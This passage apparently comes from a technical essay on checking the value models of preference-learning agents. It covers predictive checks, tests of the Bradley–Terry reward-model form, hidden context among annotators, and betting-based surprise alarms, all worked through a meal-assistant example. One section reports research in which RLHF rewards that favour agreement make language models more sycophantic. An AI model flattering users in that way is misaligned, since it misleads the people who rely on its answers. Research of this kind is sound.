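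If she asks for chocolate again, the effect on the agent's beliefs depends on how it models the bias. If it thinks the bias affects each request independently, a second request lowers the odds for vanilla to 2.5 to 1, and a third makes chocolate the more likely favourite. If it thinks the bias is permanent, it expects a biased vanilla lover to ask for chocolate every time, so the agent learns nothing from further requests, and the odds stay at 50 to 1 for vanilla even after a hundred of them. If the hypothesis space doesn't include a preference for chocolate at all, her requests can only make the agent more certain that she is biased.

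## Predictive checks on observed choices

The posteriors of the two coin agents described above look alike, but their predictions differ. In 200 tosses, the agent that settled on a 0.6 chance of heads expects about 120 heads, and the agent that settled on 0.5 expects about 100. The coin is fair and gives about 100, which matches the second agent's prediction. If the chance of heads were 0.6, a count of 100 or fewer would have a probability of about 0.003. A predictive check is a comparison like this one, between observed data and the data a fitted model would be expected to produce. An agent can run one without having a better hypothesis in mind.

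### Fit, simulate, summarise, compare

*The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) describes predictive checks as an adaptation of classical goodness-of-fit tests. The analyst works out what data the model would generate if it were true, then asks whether the observed data could plausibly have come from the same source. For an agent that learns preferences, there are four steps:

1. Fit the model, which here means updating the probability of each hypothesis on the observed choices.
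2. Simulate. Draw a hypothesis at random according to those probabilities, use it to generate an imaginary record of the same size and shape as the real one, and repeat this thousands of times.
3. Choose a test statistic T, a single number that summarises a record, such as the number of rejections.
4. Compare. The share of imaginary records in which T is at least as large as in the real record is the p-value, and a very small p-value means that the model hardly ever produces data like these.

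George Box's version, from 1980, leaves out the fitting and simulates from the prior, so statisticians call it a prior predictive check. *Posterior Predictive Checks*, a set of lecture notes, quotes his reasoning. Bayes' theorem serves to estimate parameters on the assumption that the model is adequate, and criticism of the model itself needs the older, non-Bayesian kind of test. The notes credit Donald Rubin with the posterior predictive check, in 1984, which simulates from the fitted model. In symbols, with h for a hypothesis, y for the observed record and y′ for an imaginary one, the two reference distributions are

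prior: p(y′) = Σ p(y′ | h) × p(h)

posterior: p(y′ | y) = Σ p(y′ | h) × p(h | y)

*Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) extended the method to measures that depend on the hypothesis as well as the data. One example would be the number of times the user chose the option that was less likely under the hypothesis.

The meal assistant that offered ten equally cheap and quick meals needs no simulation. Every hypothesis gives each meal a 0.1 chance of rejection, so the probability of six or more rejections in ten is

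Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k meals out of ten. This comes to about 0.00015, or one in 6,800. The prior and posterior checks agree here, because the ten meals left the assistant's probabilities where they started. The shared failure that cancelled out of Bayes' rule is exactly what the check measures.

The value model or the assumed choice rule is therefore wrong in some way. The p-value does not show which, and the agent needs further evidence to tell whether its hypotheses are inadequate or the person made mistakes.

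### The statistic decides which faults show

If the assistant reacts to the bad result by lowering β to 0, six or more rejections in ten have a probability of 0.38, and the check passes. But random choice does not explain why all the rejections fell on salty meals. A statistic that compares rejections of salty meals with rejections of unsalted ones still picks up the fault:

| Result to explain | Probability if β = 2 | Probability if β = 0 |
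|---|---|---|
| Six or more rejections in ten | 0.00015 | 0.38 |
| All six salty meals rejected, none of the other four | 0.0000007 | 0.001 |

The assistant can compute the second row only if its records show which meals were salty, though its value model doesn't need a weight for salt. Like Carey's robot with its two indistinguishable actions, an agent that logs the salted and unsalted versions of a stew as one dish cannot run this check, but it can still count rejections.

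Detecting other faults requires other statistics. If the user's preferences changed halfway through, the difference in rejections between the first five meals and the last five might reveal the change, but the total would not. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, advise analysts to think of a particular error that would undermine the conclusions they care about, then design a statistic sensitive to it. Passing the test is weak evidence that the error is absent unless the test would probably have failed had the error been present. They call this property the test's severity, a term they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo.

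Their own example comes from American elections. They modelled how income affects voting, letting each state lean more or less Republican but assuming that income had the same effect everywhere. State-by-state plots of the survey data against the fitted curves showed a poor fit. When they let the effect vary by state, they found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. A plot that pooled all the states could have hidden this variation.

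Kruschke points out that analysts can choose a statistic to get the result they want. They can keep trying statistics until one gives a small p-value if they want to reject the model, or stop at the first one that doesn't if they want to keep it. An automated agent that tries many statistics can also mistake a chance match for a real pattern. If the meal assistant records twenty irrelevant attributes, each present in six of the ten meals, the chance that at least one of them matches the six rejections exactly is about 9 per cent. An agent that searches its records for patterns therefore has to allow for the number of patterns it has tried.

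### Using the data twice

A posterior predictive check tests a model on the same data used to fit it, which critics call using the data twice. This makes the test lenient, because fitting has already moved the predictions closer to the data.

The effect appears in the version of the meal example where the salty meals happen to be quick and the unsalted ones cheap. Before learning anything, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.013 to six or more rejections. After the ten meals, when it is almost sure that its user cares only about price, it assigns them a probability of 0.025. The probability nearly doubles because the assistant has learned from the rejections.

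In the worst case, the model passes the check whatever the data. Suppose an assistant ignores price and time and estimates a single rejection rate, with every rate equally likely at the start. After six rejections in ten, its fitted model gives six or more rejections a probability of 0.58. After ten rejections in ten, it gives ten a probability of 0.52. The probability is similarly high for every count in between, so the number of rejections can never show that this model is inadequate. An assistant that learns β from the same meals has a milder form of the problem, since a lower β can fit a rejection rate of up to a half.

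Kruschke gives an example in which the leniency hides an obvious fault. He fits a straight line to 50 points that visibly curve upwards. His statistic for curvature adds up how far the two end points lie above the line and how far the two middle points lie below it. For the real data it averages 7.5, where a straight line should give 0. But the data also contain a few outliers, which widen the noise in the fitted model, so its simulated records give values from about −12 to 12. The p-value is 0.116, so the check does not reject the straight line.

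A test's power is its chance of detecting a real fault. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge a controversy over whether posterior predictive checks have enough power to be useful, and whether a modified posterior check or some form of prior check would work better. The blog post *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014) defends the method on the grounds that someone checking a model already knows it is wrong and wants to learn how it fails, rather than whether to reject it as in a hypothesis test. This defence is reasonable for a statistician with time to study plots. It is weaker for an agent that must decide whether to keep trusting its value model, because the agent needs to know how often a sound model would produce a p-value as low as the one it sees.

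The simplest remedy is to test on data that played no part in the fitting. The meal assistant could learn from ten meals and run the check on the next ten. Better still, it could choose those meals to expose it to refutation. After the misleading ten meals, it is nearly certain that its user will accept cheap food, and it expects her to accept a very cheap salty soup nine times in ten. If it offers three such soups and she refuses all of them, its model gave that a probability of about 0.001. (An agent can also update its suspicion after every single choice, which is how running alarms work.)

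### Whether checking is part of Bayesian inference

Gelman and Shalizi compare the statistician's position to what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party has to rely on another whose conduct it cannot fully control. The agent is the idealised Bayesian reasoner, often approximated in software, that is certain one of its hypotheses is exactly true. The principal is the scientist, who knows that none of them is. Since the reasoner can never leave its own hypothesis space, the scientist has to check it from outside, and they call this checking "non-Bayesian".

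An outside check can also reject a model without a specific alternative, an advantage that Gelman and Shalizi say everyone in the controversy over statistical power accepts. For example, physicists knew by about 1900 that Newtonian physics had serious problems, from evidence such as the orbit of Mercury and the photoelectric effect, well before relativity and quantum mechanics were available.

Kruschke disagrees about where the check belongs. When an analyst looks at a plot and sees a pattern in the errors, he suggests, her mind may itself be doing Bayesian inference over a large library of possible patterns, as some theories of perception hold. And when she wants a number, she should skip the p-value, write the suspected pattern into a larger model, and estimate that. In his example of the 50 points, he adds a term for curvature and a noise distribution that allows outliers. The curvature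 comes out at 0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.20 to 0.26. The larger model thus finds clearly what the p-value of 0.116 had missed. (He had generated the data from a model of that kind, so he knew the answer.)

Suppose the meal assistant takes the same step and adds a hypothesis under which salt lowers the value of a meal by 2.2. The salty meals are then worth −1.1 instead of 1.1, and the user should reject each of them with probability 0.9. This hypothesis gives the ten choices a probability of 0.9¹⁰, which is 9⁶, or about 531,000, times what the old hypotheses gave them. Even if the assistant starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against salt, it ends with odds of more than 500 to 1 in favour, and it can choose meals accordingly. Kruschke would rather estimate the new weight than compare whole models, because such comparisons can be extremely sensitive to the priors, but with a ratio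 this large the choice between the two methods hardly matters.

Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, take a position between the two. They agree with Gelman and Shalizi that inference involves more than a posterior over models, but they do not think this requires abandoning Bayesian confirmation theory, which defines evidence for a hypothesis as whatever raises its probability. A humble Bayesian still draws her conclusions by Bayes' rule, but she holds them conditionally on a model that she knows to be an idealisation, and she checks whether the model is good enough for the conclusions to apply to the real world.

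For statisticians, this dispute is partly about terminology, since all of them would check the model and then improve it, but it matters more for a machine. The meal assistant is Gelman and Shalizi's Bayesian reasoner without a scientist to check its model. If its designers give it only Bayes' rule, nobody runs the check. If they follow Kruschke, it needs a supply of candidate expansions, and it stays confident until it gets the right one. Only a separate procedure that can cast doubt on the whole posterior allows it to distrust its value model before it finds out about salt. An agent that has to decide whether to accept a correction therefore needs this separate check first, and can use Kruschke's larger model once somebody has thought of one.

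### Testing the form of a reward model

The best-known use of learned preferences is the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. From many such comparisons they fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and they then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual assumption about how scores lead to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

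P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores. This is the noisy-choice formula with two options and β = 1. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out two of its assumptions: only differences in score matter, and preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C. People violate both in practice, they say.

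The formula makes a prediction that anyone can test without knowing the scores. The odds that A beats B are P/(1 − P), and rearranging the formula gives

ln(odds that A beats B) = r(A) − r(B)

Since r(A) − r(C) is the sum of r(A) − r(B) and r(B) − r(C), log odds must add:

ln(odds of A over C) = ln(odds of A over B) + ln(odds of B over C)

Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 70 per cent of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 in each case. Adding log odds means multiplying odds, so A should beat C with odds of 49 to 9, or 84.5 per cent of the time. In 200 comparisons, that would be 169 wins, with a standard deviation of about 5. If A wins only 110, or 55 per cent, the result is more than eleven standard deviations below the prediction. Even if each 70 per cent is an estimate from 200 comparisons, the gap is still nearly six standard errors.

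A designer cannot repair this by adjusting the reward function's weights or adding features, because the function would still give each answer one score, and no three scores produce these percentages. Replacing the Bradley–Terry curve with a similar one would not help either. If the noise in people's judgements followed a bell curve, A should beat C 85.3 per cent of the time, which is almost what Bradley–Terry predicts. Under any rule by which a larger difference in score means a higher chance of winning, A should beat C at least 70 per cent of the time, because A and C differ more in score than either of the other pairs. The observed 55 per cent is inconsistent with every such rule, provided that the same people were choosing under the same conditions throughout.

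This test needs a closed loop of comparisons. If nobody ever compares A with C, a Bradley–Terry model fits the two results of 70 per cent perfectly, and its prediction of 84.5 per cent goes untested. Preference data often consist of one pair of answers for each prompt, so the answers to a prompt form no loops. To test the form of their reward model, developers would have to collect looped comparisons deliberately.

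When the form fails, training still produces scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the standard procedure finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities. Closeness is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appears in the data. What the developers learn therefore depends on what they chose to compare, as the three answers show:

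| Pair | Observed | Fitted, all pairs equally common | Fitted, A–C pairs ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 58% | 53% |
| B over C | 70% | 58% | 53% |
| A over C | 55% | 67% | 57% |

Each fitted model is roughly right about the pair that dominates its data and wrong about the other two. Both still rank A above B above C, which is enough for some uses. But a reward model must also estimate how much better one answer is than another, and the two fits' estimates differ by a factor of more than two.

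Pukdee and colleagues also show that the form does hold if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently from two separate pools. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the preferred pool to its frequency in the rejected pool. Developers can meet this condition by generating their own comparisons from a good source and a bad source, but it isn't guaranteed when human annotators choose the preferred answers.

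### When the annotators differ

The form often fails because the comparisons come from people who want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is hidden context when a company pools everyone's answers, and salt is hidden context for the meal assistant.

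Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to university. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students, but a minority badly need to know about it. Training on the pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, although mentioning it would do more good on average. They prove that when relevant context is hidden from the learner, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by the average share of comparisons each wins against the others. Borda count reflects how many people prefer an option but largely does not reflect how strongly they prefer it. *The Sign Estimator* reports a related distortion, in which standard training can give weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong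 ones too little.

A model of human preferences can pass predictive checks and still be inadequate. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers a population in which half the people put certain weights on the features of an answer and the other half put the opposite weights on them. If each person makes one comparison, every answer beats every other exactly half the time. A Bradley–Terry model with equal scores predicts this perfectly, so it passes every check on the pooled comparisons, although nobody in the population is indifferent. Collecting more comparisons of this kind, however many, would not reveal the two groups.

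The proposed solution is to offer three answers at a time. Under fairly mild conditions, including enough variety in the options, a single choice from three per person is enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. For example, suppose three answers are worth 2, 0 and −2 to half the people, and −2, 0 and 2 to the other half. Together, the two groups choose the first and third answers 44 per cent of the time each and the second 12 per cent. The equal-score model predicts a third for each answer, so it would fail this check even though it passed every pairwise one.

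In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show that an even split between two answers in anonymous two-way comparisons could mean that everyone is choosing at random, that half the people firmly prefer each answer, or that nobody has a preference but the form requires a choice. The data are identical in all three cases, so no test on them can do better than guessing. Two changes to the questionnaire would separate the cases. The first is to ask each person the same question twice. People who choose at random contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, while people with firm views contradict only each other. The rate at which people contradict each other, minus the rate at which they contradict themselves, is exactly half of what the paper calls persistent disagreement, the variance between people in their average answer. The second change is to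 let people decline to choose, which directly measures how many have no strict preference.

In the simulations, the right response was sometimes to average out noise, sometimes to personalise, and sometimes to ask further questions. A rule given only anonymous comparisons chose the right response about as often as chance. Repeating questions revealed when to personalise, and letting annotators abstain revealed when to ask more, but identifying all three cases required both. The data were artificial and built from the proofs, so the results confirm the mathematics but do not show how real annotators behave.

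Because the meal assistant has only one user, it could easily repeat the test by offering her the same six salty meals again. If she chooses at random, the probability that she rejects all six a second time is one in 64, or about 0.016. If the salt hypothesis described earlier is correct and she rejects each salty meal nine times in ten, the probability is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

Large public datasets contain little repetition. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) reports that LM Arena, a website where visitors compare language models, had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. One vote per person is not enough to find out which model gives people the most value on average, however many people vote. Suppose 40 per cent of people value model A above B by 1, and the other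 60 per cent value B above A by 0.5. A is better by 0.1 on average, but with β = 5 it wins only 44 per cent of the votes, because a vote for a much better model counts the same as a vote for a slightly better one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

A modest number of repeated votes on the same pair, by the same person on the same task, solves the problem. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value that the ranking has to get right. A simpler method, which estimates each person's values and averages them, needs a number that grows with 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the number of repetitions. Both results show how to learn from people who differ,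 but they assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a known β and don't establish whether each person does.

### Measuring hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues have a method that needs no repeated questions. Their reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, and learns from the comparisons how wide the range should be. They then compute

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within the ranges)

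A value near 1 means that the text of the answers accounts for nearly all the differences in how people rated them. If the value is low, something outside the text affected the ratings.

They tested this on a public dataset in which half the comparisons came from people judging which answer was more helpful, and half from people judging which was less harmful. The data given to the reward model did not show which criterion each comparison used.

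| Training data | r², bell-curve scores | r², scores in categories |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions of the method, combining the two kinds of judgement lowered r² considerably. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick chatbots into misbehaving. The researchers also used the method's extra information to score each answer near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that people disagreed about. With this scoring, the version with categories preferred the harmful answer for only 13 per cent of those prompts, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary model at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts.

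This is good evidence that a reward model can detect a missing input nobody has identified. But r² is hard to interpret by itself. A value of 0.53 indicates mixed objectives in one column and a single objective in the other, so a developer needs a comparable dataset to know what counts as low. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count ordinary carelessness as hidden context. A low r² therefore shows that the inputs do not determine people's choices, but the cause might be a missing value or a tired annotator.

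A bias that all the annotators share is harder to find, because it produces no disagreement to measure. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study what happens when people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, even when those people are mistaken. The learned reward picks up the bias, and training a language model on that reward can make it more sycophantic. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the bias in the reward predicted the direction in which the model's behaviour changed.

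Predictive checks cannot detect a bias that fits the choice model. Suppose every annotator adds the same bonus to the score of any answer that agrees with her. Her choices then follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with the bonus as part of the score. Log odds add across pairs, repeated questions get consistent answers, and r² can be very high. The reward model predicts people's choices correctly, but those choices are a poor guide to what is good for them. Finding the fault requires checking the reward against evidence other than the choices, such as whether the answers are true.

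### If no single utility function exists

All the repairs so far assume that each person has some utility function, even if it is not the one in the model. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, denies this, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. On this view, values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so a learner has no correct weights to discover. Any utility function puts all outcomes in a single order, so it must suppress some real conflicts. An agent can keep several objectives and decline to rank the options that trade one off against another, but Spizzirri replies that this only postpones the problem, because the agent has to pick one option when it acts, and that takes an implicit weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision.

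The clearest evidence a check could find on this question would be a stable cycle in one person's choices. Suppose the meal assistant's user picks rice over noodles in 16 of 20 comparisons, noodles over soup in 16 of 20, and soup over rice in 16 of 20. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds around any loop must sum to zero, since each score is added once and subtracted once. Here they sum to about 4.2. Yet each dish wins exactly half its comparisons overall, so the best-fitting model gives all three the same score and predicts even odds for every comparison. The number of wins for each dish matches that prediction, so an assistant that checked only those totals would attribute the user's choices to chance. It could detect the mistake with a statistic that measures the direction of the loop, because random choice would produce three results at least that lopsided, in that direction, only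 about twice in ten million attempts.

The cycle has to be within one person. Pooled data can look irrational when nobody is. The 70, 70 and 55 per cent in the earlier example could come from a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking of the three answers and never deviates from it:

| Ranking, best first | Share of people |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 22.5% |
| C, A, B | 22.5% |
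| A, C, B | 7.5% |
| B, A, C | 7.5% |

Options that a person cannot compare need not produce a cycle. The user may hesitate between the dish her children like and the one her grandmother used to make, and choose each about half the time. A model that gives the two dishes equal scores predicts this. Slightly improving one of the dishes is a better test. Suppose she chooses the children's dish with a good dessert over the same dish without one 70 per cent of the time. If the two original dishes had equal scores, she should also choose the dish with dessert over the grandmother's dish 70 per cent of the time, because log odds add. If she still splits her choices evenly, the two original dishes were not equally good to her in the sense that a utility function requires.

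That result would not prove Berlin right. She would behave in much the same way if she had a utility function each evening but thought mainly of her children on some evenings and of her grandmother on others. That would be hidden context, and recording her mood might repair the model. Letting her decline to choose would help somewhat, though Saravanan and colleagues warn against reading every abstention as a sign that the options cannot be compared. A designer can also fit a utility function to any cycle by counting "soup when the alternative was rice" as a different outcome from "soup when the alternative was noodles", but the model then no longer predicts anything about pairs of dishes the user has not yet compared.

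Part of the objection also cannot be tested by any check on choices. Spizzirri argues that the same choice can express a deep commitment, a passing whim or a wish to conform, and that recording more choices cannot show which. If the user always cooks the children's dish because the children complain loudest, a utility function will predict her dinners very well, even if she thinks no number could represent what she gives up by never making the other dish.

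## Surprise thresholds and running alarms

A predictive check examines a completed record, but a meal assistant whose user objects to tonight's dinner has to decide tonight whether to trust its estimate. It needs a measure of misfit that it can update after every choice, and a threshold at which it begins to doubt its value model. Surprise is the obvious candidate, but *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions from research on the brain, and some of them would never raise an alarm in the meal case.

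### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. Using base 2 gives surprisal in bits, and each extra bit corresponds to half the probability. The meal assistant gives every meal a 0.9 chance of acceptance, so an acceptance has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and a rejection has 3.32.

Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs after the observation and the beliefs before it:

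Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h | y) × log₂(P(h | y) / P(h))

where the sum runs over the hypotheses h, and y is the observation. If y leaves every probability unchanged, the Bayesian surprise is zero, however improbable y was.

Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people watching video clips and found that 72 per cent of gaze shifts landed on places with above-average Bayesian surprise. Bayesian surprise predicted gaze better than a measure that picked out unusual features. A shower of randomly coloured pixels illustrates the difference. Each frame is a pattern the viewer has never seen, so surprisal stays high, but the viewer soon stops learning anything from the frames. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* discusses this as the "snow-screen paradox", after the static on an untuned television.

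The two measures also come apart for the meal assistant. The table treats each record as a single observation.

| Record | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|
| One choice of the stew over the stir-fry | 1.0 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Ten equally cheap and quick meals, six rejected | 20.5 bits | 0 |
| Ten meals in which the salty ones are quick, six rejected | 10.1 bits | 1.48 bits |

The six rejections that no hypothesis can explain produce no Bayesian surprise. In the last row, the assistant becomes almost certain of a false hypothesis, and its Bayesian surprise is close to 1.58 bits, the maximum for three hypotheses that start out equally likely. So Bayesian surprise measures how much the agent has learned within its hypothesis space, but doesn't indicate whether that space is adequate.

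Itti and Baldi treat an observation that is improbable under every hypothesis as a false positive, because it doesn't help the observer choose between the hypotheses. That makes sense for a system deciding where to look, but an agent checking its own hypotheses most needs to detect these observations.

### How much surprise to expect

A fixed limit on total surprisal will not work, because any particular long record is improbable. Suppose a satisfied user rejects 10 meals out of 100, exactly as the assistant expects. The particular sequence of acceptances and rejections had a probability of about one in 130 trillion, which is a surprisal of 46.9 bits. With a limit of 20 bits, the assistant would raise a false alarm after about 43 meals.

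The agent should instead compare the surprisal with the amount its model predicted. For one meal, the expected surprisal is

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits

or 4.7 bits for ten meals. The observed record carries

4 × 0.15 + 6 × 3.32 = 20.5 bits

The standard deviation for ten meals is about 3 bits, so the record is more than five standard deviations above the expected value.

This comparison fails if the assistant lowers β to 0, because it then gives each of the 1,024 possible records of ten meals the same probability. Every record has a surprise of exactly 10 bits, which is also the expected amount, so nothing the user does can trigger the alarm. An agent that is free to attribute rejections to noise can therefore disable the alarm, even when every rejected meal is salty.

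### Betting against the model

Checking an alarm after every meal can also cause false alarms. Someone who recomputes an ordinary p-value after each observation, and stops at the first one below 1 per cent, will eventually stop even if the model is true. Statisticians avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, imagines a sceptic who starts with one dollar and bets on each observation at the odds the model implies. If the model is true, these bets are fair, so the sceptic cannot expect a profit. A large profit is therefore evidence against the model. Shafer suggests that multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

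The return on such a bet is an e-value, meaning a number that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the model is true. The simplest e-value, as *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) explains, is a likelihood ratio:

e = q(y) / p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability the model gave to the observation, and q(y) is the probability a rival gave it. If the model is true, the average of e is Σ p(y) × q(y)/p(y). The p(y) cancels, leaving the sum of the rival's probabilities, which is 1. As observations arrive, the sceptic multiplies their e-values. The running product is a martingale under the model, meaning its expected next value equals its present value.

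Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the false alarms:

P(the product ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Markov's inequality gives the same limit for a single moment, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents Ville's result as the extension of that inequality to all moments at once. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates the result with a gambler making fair bets, who has at most an even chance of ever doubling her money. An agent can therefore check the product as often as it likes. If it raises the alarm when the product reaches 100, the chance that a true model ever sets off the alarm is at most 1 per cent, however many meals the agent serves.

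For the meal assistant, let the rival be a user who accepts each meal with probability one half. A rejection multiplies the sceptic's money by 0.5/0.1, or 5. An acceptance multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, or 0.556. After ten meals the sceptic has

5⁶ × 0.556⁴ ≈ 1,488

dollars, well past the threshold of 100. The product first passes 100 somewhere between the third meal and the ninth, depending on the order of the rejections. Its logarithm is 10.5 bits, which is the model's 20.5 bits of surprisal minus the rival's 10. The betting alarm therefore compares the model's surprisal with a rival's surprisal, where the earlier comparison used the model's own expectation.

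The guarantee covers an endless run, so the threshold is higher than a short run needs. If the assistant's model were true, the product would reach 100 within ten meals only about 0.4 per cent of the time. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives lower thresholds for testers who fix the number of observations in advance, but they may lose the guarantee if they continue past that number. The threshold is also higher than necessary because the product moves in jumps and usually overshoots it, though *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) treats this effect as minor.

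A value model contains several hypotheses, and an alarm is false if any of them is true. According to *Betting on Bets* (2026), the guarantee still holds if, for each hypothesis, the running total never exceeds the winnings from some fair bet against it. A simple way to ensure this is to compute the ratio for every hypothesis and use the smallest as the running total. The three meal hypotheses made identical predictions, so all three ratios are 1,488 and the alarm is evidence against the whole hypothesis space.

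Like the p-value from a predictive check, though, the alarm does not show whether the value model or the assumed choice rule is wrong. A user who taps buttons at random would also set it off, and the rival model would fit that user's choices perfectly.

### Alarms for a change of mind

Change-point detection looks for a particular fault, a shift in the person's preferences. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe an agent that allows for a small probability c of an abrupt change before each observation. After a change, every hypothesis is as likely as it was at the very start. The agent monitors a ratio called the Bayes factor surprise:

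S = P(y | original prior) / P(y | current beliefs)

The agent then mixes two updates. It gives weight mS/(1 + mS), where m = c/(1 − c), to restarting from the original prior, and the remaining weight to ordinary learning.

Suppose the assistant is 98.7 per cent sure, correctly, that only price matters to the user. The user then gets a pay rise and begins to choose expensive quick dishes over cheap slow ones. The first such choice had a probability of 0.5 under the original prior and 0.12 under the current beliefs, so S is about 4. If c is 0.01, the assistant gives only 4 per cent of the weight to starting again. Even so, "only time matters" becomes its leading hypothesis after three such choices, compared with eleven under ordinary updating.

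The ratio S is another bet against the agent's current beliefs, with the agent's original prior as the rival. Over the ten equally cheap and quick meals, the assistant's beliefs never moved from the prior, so S is exactly 1 at every meal and a restart changes nothing, even though the assistant's hypotheses had failed to account for salt since the first dinner. Restarting gives an agent only the hypotheses it had before, so it helps if the person has moved from one of them to another, but not if her preferences were never among them.

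### Learning more slowly

Safe Bayes, which Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen test in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, responds to misfit by reducing the weight of the data. It raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian learning, and at η = 0 the agent never learns. To choose η, the algorithm works through the data in order, once for each candidate value, such as 1, ½ and ¼. Before each observation, it uses that value of η to compute the posterior from the earlier data. It then calculates the average surprisal of the observation under a hypothesis drawn at random from this posterior, and adds it to a running total. The algorithm chooses the value of η with the lowest total, or the largest such value if there is a tie.

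Scoring hypotheses individually is essential because an ordinary Bayesian agent predicts with a weighted average of its hypotheses, and when all of them are wrong, the average can predict far better than any one of them. Grünwald and van Ommen generated data in which half the points lay at exactly the same spot and the rest were noisy, then fitted models that assumed equal noise everywhere. By about the 90th point, the average had beaten the best single hypothesis by a margin that had a probability below e⁻³⁰ under the model, or more than 43 bits of surprisal. Yet until about 100 points, the squared prediction error of the fitted curves was roughly three times that of the best hypothesis. In one such example, Safe Bayes chose a learning rate η of about 0.4 and predicted well. With a correct model, it did hardly any worse than ordinary Bayes, and sometimes better. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian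 methods did not work.

At η = 1, the gap between the two scores is a form of Bayesian surprise, the version in Modirshanechi and colleagues that swaps the old and new beliefs in Itti and Baldi's formula. A large total gap means that the agent's beliefs keep shifting. For example, a coin may be fair while the agent considers only two equally wrong probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.8. At most moments the posterior strongly favors one of them, as Yang and Zhu found in a similar case, but occasionally it shifts to the other. Grünwald and van Ommen argue that the total gap then grows roughly with the square root of the number of tosses, much faster than it should if one of the candidates were true. Safe Bayes can therefore detect overconfidence that is not visible in any single posterior.

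It does not detect the missing salt. When the three hypotheses agree about every meal, the learning rate makes no difference to the score, so all the rates tie and the algorithm chooses 1. The misleading version is worse. When the salty meals are quick, "only price matters" predicts each of the ten responses better than the other two hypotheses do. Faster learning therefore always scores better, and Safe Bayes again chooses 1, whatever the order of the meals. The assistant ends up 98.7 per cent sure of a false hypothesis with the algorithm's full approval. (At a rate of 0.4 it would have been only 84 per cent sure, which is below the 88 per cent at which it stops asking before it orders.)

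A lower rate also has a drawback when people need to correct the agent. The agent treats corrections as ordinary evidence, so it discounts them along with everything else. It stays less certain and is more willing to ask, but each answer changes its beliefs less.

### Thirty bits of unexpected evidence

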